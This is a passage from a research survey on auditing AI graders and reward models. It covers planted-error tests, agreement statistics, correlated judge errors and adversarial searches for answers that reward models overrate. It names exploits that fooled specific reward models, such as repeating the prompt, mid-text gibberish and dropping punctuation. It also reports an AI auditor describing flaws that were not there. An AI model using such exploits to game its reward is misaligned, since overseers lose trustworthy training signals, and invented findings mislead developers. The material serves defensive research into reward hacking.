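The models in both studies are now out of date. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on engineering calculations. They took 120 solutions with no known errors and planted one defect in each. In 60 they changed a digit in an intermediate result, and in the other 60 they misstated a rule or formula but left the numbers unchanged. For example, one solution gave the hydraulic radius of a channel as perimeter divided by area, while the calculation beside it still divided area by perimeter.

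Each judge saw the altered step and the original separately. An error counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original.

| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Digit slips caught | Original steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |

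GPT-5 gave the right verdict in 183 of 240 cases, or 76%, but missed two thirds of the misstated rules. The judges could also label a step "Other", a category for nonsense and formatting errors. Counting that label as a catch raises the best result for misstated rules to 33 of 60. Programs that checked only the numbers caught none of the misstated rules.

Flaws in research plans can be harder to judge than mistakes in a calculation. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from prominent machine-learning papers and had language models write each one up as a plan. The models then made a second version with one flaw in its method. The flawed plan might tune one method more carefully than the method it was compared with, or let test data leak into training. The typical edit changed 2% of a plan of about 1,050 words.

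Models chose the sounder plan in each of 1,858 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if they were right both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6%, excluding pairs it declined to judge. Order strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time but was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs.

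A grader used in training often scores one answer at a time. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each plan separately, every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it saw the two plans side by side. Opus 5 was again the best, scoring the original plan higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models often noticed the altered detail but didn't treat it as a serious flaw. Some called it standard practice. One model preferred a plan that leaked information about the answers, because the plan disclosed the leak. Doddapaneni and colleagues had seen similar behavior in judges that described an error in their explanation but left the score unchanged. Training uses only the score, so a flaw that the reviewer notices but doesn't penalize is as harmful as one it misses.

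*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) describes a test in which the work under review was a model. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The flaws were large; the first, for example, would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

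OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only submit made-up patients and read the predictions. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its reports in advance and had a program apply them. Before the first run, they noticed that error messages from failed queries exposed the code that added the flaw, and they corrected this.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it as the first problem in 68 of those 69. All three failures involved the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed risk factors.

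GPT-6 Astra still reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the controls, which had no planted flaw. It listed 17 problems on average in these runs, compared with 10 for the flawed models. Most of the reports that failed Liu and Yang's check described real but tiny irregularities. About 15% of all the reports they could check described problems that they could not find in the model. Because GPT-6 Astra nearly always reported a problem, a developer would have learned very little from knowing only that it had reported one.

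### How many plants are enough

A reviewer who catches every planted error may still miss others of the same kind. If the true miss rate is *p* and the auditor plants *n* independent errors, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a reviewer catches all 60 planted errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate for such errors is 4.9%. A reviewer who misses 1% of such errors would have a 55% chance of catching all 60. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 planted errors if the reviewer misses none, or about 4,700 if the reviewer misses one.

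Whether 5% is low enough depends on how many flawed answers the reviewer will see. The small training run by Lyu and colleagues involved 76,800 graded answers. If 1% of that many answers had a particular flaw, about 38 of them would earn undeserved rewards at a miss rate of 5%, and about one would at a miss rate of 0.1%.

Each kind of flaw needs its own planted errors. Doddapaneni and colleagues had between 49 and 149 for each of their 22 kinds, so a reviewer that caught every planted error of one kind could still have a miss rate as high as 2% to 6%, depending on the kind. They would have needed about 66,000 planted errors in total to lower that limit to 0.1% for every kind.

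Repeated reviews of the same flaw do not count as separate plants. If an auditor runs *m* reviews of each flaw, and the results of those reviews have correlation ρ, then *n* reviews in total are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the stroke experiment, the three runs on a flawed model always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the 72 runs were worth 24. Liu and Yang accordingly give a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the share of flaws found. Treating the runs as independent would have narrowed it to 88% to 99%.

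A perfect score by human experts has the same problem. To check their problem templates, Gull and colleagues had experts in five branches of engineering review them with some planted defects mixed in, such as wrong constants and flipped signs. The experts rejected the planted defects in all 60 readings. But three experts read each defect, so there were only 20 distinct ones. If the experts tended to miss the same things, the 60 readings could provide as little information as 20 independent ones, which would leave a miss rate of up to 14% possible.

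A test also needs many controls, because natural errors are rare. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 steps, of which 1% are wrong, and it catches 70% of the wrong steps and flags 1% of the right ones. It will flag 70 wrong steps and 99 right ones, so most of its flags will be false alarms. A judge with this false-alarm rate would still have a 30% chance of flagging none of 120 controls. The judge that Gull and colleagues chose for their benchmark flagged none of its controls, but human experts confirmed only 7 of the 15 flags it raised on ordinary solutions with correct final answers.

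All of this assumes that the planted errors really are errors. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in machine learning to examine a sample of their pairs, and estimate from this that 86% of the benchmark is valid. In most of the invalid pairs, the altered method was different but not clearly worse. Among the sampled pairs that three leading models had all got wrong, only 66% were valid, so about a third of those shared misses may not have been real misses.

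The choice of planted errors also affects the measured miss rate. Ebadian and colleagues left out pairs that some models had already solved in both orders, and OpenAI's contractors looked for bugs that a critic sometimes missed. Hard errors are useful for comparing reviewers, but their miss rates are too high to copy directly into a blind-spot map.

### Planted and natural errors

The bound also applies only to errors like the ones the auditor planted. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting bugs in a program to estimate how many natural ones it had. If testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs along with 40 natural ones, the 80% catch rate suggests there were 50 natural bugs in total, so 10 remain. But if the testers catch only 40% of natural bugs, there were 100 natural bugs, and 60 remain.

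McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI made one of the few direct comparisons between inserted bugs and natural ones, using natural bugs in ChatGPT's code that raters had already caught. Human reviews were more likely to cover every serious problem in the code with natural bugs, which were also less severe on average. The inserted bugs were therefore harder to find, so planted-error tests might overstate how much a reviewer misses.

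However, the natural bugs were ones that somebody had already found. Suppose half of all natural bugs are easy, with a 90% chance of being caught by a reviewer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Reviewers catch half of them overall. But 90% of the bugs they catch are easy, so a second reviewer given only those bugs would catch 82%. Inserted bugs with a catch rate of 60% would then look harder than natural ones, even though they are easier than the average natural bug.

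Raters overlook natural errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its review agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without CriticGPT gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures cover different selections of answers, but the first rater had missed at least some of the errors.

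CriticGPT's success with inserted bugs did not carry over to difficult natural ones. In another experiment, contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions to a hard programming problem and had to choose the one that passed the tests. Reviews by an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had needed many samples to find any correct solutions to these problems, and they suspect that one short review was too little effort to expose the bugs in the incorrect ones.

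When developers use planted errors to train a reviewer as well as to test it, the tests can also miss blind spots that the training created. CriticGPT learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Testing it on more bugs from the same source would not have revealed this.

Results from engineering suggest that natural errors can be harder to judge than planted ones. The experts unanimously rejected the 20 planted defects but agreed less about the real templates. Twenty-two real templates were rejected by at least one of their three expert readers, but 23 of the 66 readings of those templates (35%) ended in approval. Some of the rejections may have been unjustified, so the 35% is not a miss rate, but it suggests that the planted defects were unusually clear.

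LLM judges show a larger gap. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each caught 72% of the planted digit slips. Gull and colleagues tried an earlier version of the grading system in which the same two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro each accepted at least 90% of the natural mistakes they judged, excluding mistakes made by one weaker model. The comparison is rough because that system showed the judges mainly steps it could not match to the reference solution, while the planted-error test showed them one step at a time.

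Planted errors are most useful for flaws that are too rare to study otherwise. Gull and colleagues planted misstated rules because these almost never appeared in their sample of natural solutions with correct answers. Of the 178 incorrect steps in those solutions, 175 were calculation slips. Misstated rules would therefore rank low on the exposure measure at the start of training, despite their high miss rate. They could rank higher if a policy began to write them more often.

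Auditors can plant only the flaws they think of. Someone listing likely mistakes in mathematics would probably not include a lone "{", but Huang and colleagues trained a policy that produced one, and the verifier accepted it as a solution. Experts can also miss flaws they don't expect. All three experts had approved an earlier version of one engineering template before one of them objected, in the fifth round of checking, that the problem involved compressing organic compounds at temperatures where they would decompose.

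Real mistakes can fill some of these gaps. Guijin Son and colleagues built the SPOT collection from published papers that their authors later corrected or retracted. It includes errors that nobody would have thought to plant, but again only those that somebody eventually found. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle errors that look more like a model's own. Auditors can also sample the starting policy's answers on tasks where tests or proofs show which are wrong, and check which wrong answers the reviewer accepts.

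### Reviewers who expect a test

People may look harder when they know that someone has planted errors. The engineering experts knew there were planted errors, but not in which templates, and they solved an example from each template by hand before seeing the official solution. Few reviewers are that thorough in everyday work. Airport screeners also know that test images will appear, but the tests never stop, so they have no test-free period in which to relax.

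The prompt can have a similar effect on language models. Ebadian and colleagues took 896 pairs of plans that at least one of three leading models had failed, and told Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one plan in each pair contained a flaw. Both models became more accurate, and naming the category of flaw helped further. Many of the original errors were therefore not due to a lack of knowledge, but an ordinary grading prompt doesn't give these hints.

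Liu and Yang's prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for the same three kinds of problem they had planted. A program they wrote to look for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. They acknowledge that their experiment does not show what GPT-6 Astra would find without being told what to look for.

A prompt that asks for flaws can also produce more false alarms, so much of the apparent improvement might come from a lower threshold for reporting flaws. Auditors should therefore include controls whenever they change the prompt. Ebadian and colleagues' comparisons avoid this problem because the model had to choose one of two plans and could not score better by criticizing both.

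The prevalence effect may not apply to a model that grades each answer in a fresh session, because the model has no memory of how rare flaws have been. It could apply to a model that grades a long batch in a single conversation. An auditor could test this by keeping the prompt fixed and varying the share of flawed answers in the batch.

The safest test for any reviewer uses the same instructions, format and time limit as the actual grading. Auditors could also slip answers with planted errors into the reviewer's queue throughout training, as airports do with fake threats in baggage screening, and exclude those scores from the policy's updates. The reviewer would then have no separate test to prepare for, and the auditors could watch for changes in the miss rate.

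## What disagreement between reviewers reveals and hides

Planted errors test only for flaws that an auditor thought of. Comparing reviewers on ordinary answers can reveal others. If an answer is either right or wrong and two reviewers give it opposite verdicts, one of them has made a mistake. An auditor can find such cases without knowing the right verdict in advance. When the reviewers agree, they may both be right or both be wrong.

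### Measuring agreement

Suppose reviewers A and B each accept or reject the same 100 answers:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, but mostly because both accept nearly everything. If each had picked 90 answers to accept at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

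κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If A and B had both accepted 45 answers and both rejected 45, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

A high agreement rate can be misleading in practice too. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, had experts and a language model rate how well peer reviewers supported their statements, on a scale from 0 to 2. The two ratings were within one point of each other 98.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.48, even when weighted to give partial credit for near misses.

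Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. If A and B share a blind spot, every bad answer they both accept because of it counts as agreement. Two identical copies of a bad reviewer would have a kappa of 1.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

With three or more reviewers, an auditor can estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree, but only under a strong assumption. Suppose A is right with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, whether the answer is good or bad, and they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

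agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

which rearranges to

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

A third reviewer, C, adds two more equations of this kind, giving three equations for three unknown accuracies. Say A and B agree on 82% of answers, and each of them agrees with C on 74%. Then (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. B has the same accuracy, and C is right 80% of the time. The auditor has to rule out a second solution, in which all three do worse than chance.

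The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, originally for errors in medical records. It allows a reviewer to have different error rates on good and bad answers. A program estimates them as follows:

1. It guesses the right verdict on each answer by majority vote.
2. It calculates every reviewer's error rates as if those guesses were correct.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is good, so that more accurate reviewers count for more.
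4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the truth. Once the auditor knows that an answer is bad, learning that A accepted it must not change the probability that B did. Shared blind spots violate this assumption, and so do answers that every reviewer finds hard to judge.

Suppose A and B are wrong on the same 20% of answers, while C is right 90% of the time and errs independently of them. A and B then agree on every answer, and each agrees with C on 74% of answers. The equations above give A and B an accuracy of 100% and C an accuracy of 74%. The calculation treats the errors A and B share as correct verdicts, so it counts C as wrong when C correctly disagrees with them, even though C is the most accurate of the three.

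Dawid–Skene assumes that reviewers make errors independently of one another, given the correct answer, and language models often break this assumption. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Combining their answers with Dawid–Skene gave the right verdict 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On three other sets of tasks, Dawid–Skene was never more than 0.8 points better than voting. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used Dawid–Skene to estimate a ceiling on how often two models would both accept a false claim. On claims about film reviews, 51 of 78 pairs of models exceeded their ceiling.

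### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many flaws two reviewers have missed.

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 flaws in a set of answers, B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B has found 18 of A's 30 flaws, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all flaws, then B's 24 are 60% of the total, which is

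30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

A and B have together found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different flaws, so an estimated four remain. Mills's estimate from planted bugs uses the same arithmetic, with the planted bugs in place of A's list.

Now suppose there are 20 more flaws that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because they concern a subject neither knows. All three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60. The reviewers have found 60% of the flaws instead of 90%. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if A and B look for different kinds of flaw and their lists hardly overlap.

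A third reviewer, C, who works differently could expose the problem. If C finds 30 flaws spread evenly over the true 60, only about 18 of them will already be on A's or B's list, compared with about 27 if the estimated total of 40 were correct. But if C has the same blind spot as A and B, C's list will appear to confirm the estimate.

Real reviewers find quite different flaws. Phan and colleagues collected the flaws that human reviewers and five automated systems raised in 600 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. A language model checked each flaw against the paper and merged duplicates. On average, a human review mentioned 31% of the critical flaws in this pool and 25% of the minor ones. Reviewer2, the automated system that found the most, caught 64% and 47%. But the pool included its own finds, which favors systems that raise many flaws.

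Of the pooled flaws from human reviewers, 83.6% were each raised by only one reviewer. These passed the language model's check nearly as often as flaws raised by several reviewers (94.2% versus 96.4%), although the model rarely rejected anything. Ignoring every flaw that only one reviewer raised would therefore have discarded most of the valid ones.

The pool contains only flaws that somebody raised. If there were critical flaws that no reviewer or system noticed, the average human review caught less than 31% of the total.

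### Using disagreements

Reviewers can disagree without anyone having made a mistake, because some questions have more than one reasonable answer. Two verdicts are too few to tell ambiguity from error. Kohli used sentence pairs from a collection in which 100 people labeled each pair. If 97 people choose one label and three choose another, the three probably made a mistake. If the split is 55 to 45, the question is probably ambiguous, and counting the 45 as errors would falsely indicate a blind spot. Disagreement among models is a poor substitute for these human labels. Kohli found that the nine models tended to disagree on the same pairs as people did, but the correlation was only 0.30.

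Auditors can also compare a reward model with the human labels it learned from. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for an open reward model and 160,800 pairs of texts that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of the pairs, the model still gave the higher score to the text people had rejected, after training on those same pairs. In 8% of all pairs, it agreed with the human label before this training and disagreed afterward.

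To look for an explanation, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the same pairs. It rated neither text as more helpful or harmless in 73% of them. In the rest, it agreed with the human label 86% of the time when the reward model had agreed with that label both before and after training, but only 34% of the time when the reward model had disagreed with it both times.

Two separately trained models thus disagreed with many of the same human labels. Those labels may have been mistakes, or the models may have shared a bias, and an auditor would have to read the pairs to find out which. When Revel and colleagues read some of the data, they often could not tell which text was better, so some labels were probably close to arbitrary. A second reward model can also help during an adversarial search by picking out answers that only the first one scores highly.

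Disagreement can also help decide which answers a person should check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, which human and AI raters judged accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict, so it measured how often the AI agreed with itself rather than with people.

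The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Using the human verdicts for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This kind of routing cannot catch confident mistakes. Judging from the figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it did not send to a person. If a blind spot led the AI to the same wrong verdict on a sentence in all 50 runs, that sentence would never reach a person.

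### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is an early large comparison, covering 71 models on a leaderboard of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

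Part of the overlap must come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. This hardly matters for training, because a policy can exploit a shared mistake whatever its cause. The overlap also inflated weaker models' scores when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever that model had made the same mistake.

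These models are now old, but newer tests give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the models disagreed, one of them nearly always had the right answer, but voting did not reliably pick it out.

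Kohli converts this kind of overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes, using the same correction that applies to repeated reviews of one planted flaw. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of them would have been wrong. Changing the prompt's wording or the randomness of sampling made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, with a correlation of 0.456.

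Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable minority readings. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. On RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0.

### Why a shared error can stay hidden

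Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of bad answers that two reviewers both accept. If their false-positive rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two reviewers each accept 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, both accept the same bad answer 1% of the time, but this rises to 3.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

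Suppose also that 20% of all answers are bad and that the reviewers accept every good one. An answer accepted by one reviewer has a 2.4% chance of being bad. If the other reviewer accepts it too, the chance falls to 0.25% if their errors are independent and to 0.9% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Agreement is evidence that an answer is good, but weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent. These figures are averages over ordinary answers. Inside a blind spot that both reviewers share, the second acceptance adds no evidence, and training may produce many answers that fall there.

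Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an auditor cannot estimate the reviewers' shared error from their scores alone without further assumptions. Suppose five judges all give a long answer 8 points and a short one 6. The true values might be 8 and 6, or they might be 5 and 6, with all five judges overrating the long answer by three points. The scores, and any measure of disagreement based on them, are the same in both cases. Only outside evidence, such as a proof checker's result or a trusted expert's judgment, can settle which is true.

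An auditor can use contradictions to find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues showed models a claim and its opposite separately, for example, that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the auditor doesn't know which one it is.

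After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. In many of the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so they looked like two reviewers who were both right. On three of the four datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but counting contradictions gave lower bounds of only 2% to 11%.

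Developers sometimes train a policy against the average score of several reward models, called an ensemble, so that a flaw in one has less effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reported that this reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because every member shared some flaws. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching theorem that an ensemble with a shared bias converges on the policy favored by that bias.

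In an experiment by Afrin and Shihab, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems, and five judges chose one answer per problem by their average score. They chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the judges averaged when choosing alone. The best single judge, picked in advance using other problems, reached 7.5%, within the margin of error of the five judges' combined result. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so even the five judges together usually missed a correct answer when there was one. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average.

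### Mixing model families, and people with models

Choosing judges from different developers does not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

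The share for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families. Accuracy reduced the share more than diversity did. Reading a verdict from the model's activations instead of its answer cut the share from 13.3% to 9.1% with the first type of classifier, almost entirely because the verdicts were more accurate.

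Kohli's panel has the same weakness. Its three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the panel's effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

People's errors seem to be less alike than those of language models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks. But this estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it misses habits that particular raters share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The human figures come from other questions, so the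 size of the gap is uncertain.

Adding people to a panel of models therefore looks more promising than adding another model, as long as the people form their own judgments. Jain and colleagues tested several ways to help human raters with sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did better than unaided raters when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, in effect adopting some of its errors. People who see a verdict first may also look mainly for reasons to confirm it.

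Raters who saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had collected were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong. In a follow-up experiment, majority votes of raters given this kind of evidence raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. But once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

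People and models can still share blind spots, because reward models learn from human preferences and can copy people's mistakes. An auditor who wants to rely on agreement can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and counting those that both miss. The bound on a single reviewer's miss rate then applies to the pair's joint miss rate, with the same limits.

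## Searching for answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly

Planting errors and comparing reviewers both start from existing answers. Training can lead a policy to write answers unlike any of these, and an adversarial search tries to find such answers before training begins. An attacker, usually a language model, writes answers to a prompt, receives the reward model's score for each one, and learns to write answers that score higher.

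### Why a high score is not enough

Good answers also score highly, so a high score alone doesn't show that the reward model made a mistake. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried the most obvious search as a baseline, training a policy against a reward model for three times as many steps as it needed to reach its best performance. They then checked its answers with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. They counted an answer as a clear failure if the first model scored it above average and the larger model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On new prompts, only about 1% of attempts produced a clear failure. The policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

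A useful search needs evidence that an answer is bad, and that evidence must come from outside the reward model under test. The choice of evidence also determines which flaws the search will miss.

### Using a second reward model

Bukharin and colleagues get their evidence from a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores low. If *R*₁ is the target's score and *R*₂ the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the attacker's reward is

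*R*₁ − λ*R*₂ if *R*₁ > *T*, and *R*₁ − *C* otherwise.

*T* is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The constant *C* ensures that an answer scoring below the threshold *T* always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, and Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12.

Suppose λ is 10 and *T* is 0. An answer that the target scores 3 and the second model scores 2 gives the attacker a reward of 3 − 20 = −17. Such an answer is probably good. An answer that the target scores 0.5 and the second model scores −2 gives a reward of 0.5 + 20 = 20.5, so the attacker learns to write more answers like it. Rewarding any disagreement would be less effective, because two models can both score an answer highly but give it different scores.

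Finally, a filter keeps only the answers that beat the threshold and have an unusually large value of *R*₁ − λ*R*₂ compared with ordinary answers. The full method produced clear failures in 93% of attempts on the training prompts. This rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights for the two models, and zero without the threshold.

The second model's low score is good evidence only when the disagreement is large. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and answer quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers.

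Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to a second answer but a judge preferred the second.

| Reward model | Typical flaw in the answers found | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
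| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human judges saw only 50 answers per method, so their percentages are uncertain by several points. But the gap between 83% and 24% for the 70-billion-parameter model is far too large to be chance. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models used as judges may overrate some of the same answers that the reward model does. An auditor who relied on Llama 405B alone would have dismissed most of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as harmless.

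To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad answer they found with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so if the search had mistaken a good answer for a bad one, that pair would have trained the new model to penalize good answers.

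Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In the synthetic experiments, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that reward hacking set in later or did less damage. The repaired model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, too small a gain to predict the difference in training. Using many more than 1,000 of the attacker's answers made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because those answers were too similar. The procedure took about three times as much compute as normal training.

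### Answers of a known class

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do without a second reward model. They look for answers that meet two conditions:

1. The answer clearly belongs to a known class, either preferred or non-preferred.
2. The reward model's score contradicts that class.

To meet the first condition, the method uses a different policy for each class of answer. A policy trained on human preferences generates the preferred answers, and a policy trained on the same data with the labels swapped generates the non-preferred ones. At each step, a program compares the policy's five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and favors the one that moves the reward model's score in the wrong direction. The policy might well have chosen any of these tokens anyway, so the answer should stay in its class.

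The second condition compares the new answer's score with the scores of the original pair. A new preferred answer is a failure if it scores lower than the original non-preferred one, and a new non-preferred answer is a failure if it scores higher than the original preferred one.

In one example, the prompt asked for help with a cyberattack on a financial institution. A refusal full of misspellings and stray capital letters scored −1.2, while the non-preferred answer, which suggested ways to carry out the attack, scored 2.1. The original preferred answer, which scored 3.3, also described an attack. The labels in a preference dataset record only which of two answers people liked better, so a preferred answer can still be bad.

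Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on two public harmlessness datasets, with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checking that the new answers stayed in their class. It was better than random edits, or edits based on a list of suspected biases, at finding good answers that score too low. It had no such advantage for bad answers that score too high, and it missed some of them. Choosing from ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more, but made the text less readable. The method's weakness at finding bad answers is a drawback for auditors who want to prevent reward hacking, because accepting bad answers did more harm than rejecting good ones in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

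For retraining, Pathmanathan and Huang made new versions of the answers in the 5% of training pairs that they expected to influence the reward model most. This enlarged one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. To test the retrained models, they padded test answers, capitalized or misspelled harmful words, and repeated harmful phrases. The retrained models withstood these changes 35% to 45% better on average, although capitalization was an exception. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both drops are within the margin of error for 512 test pairs.

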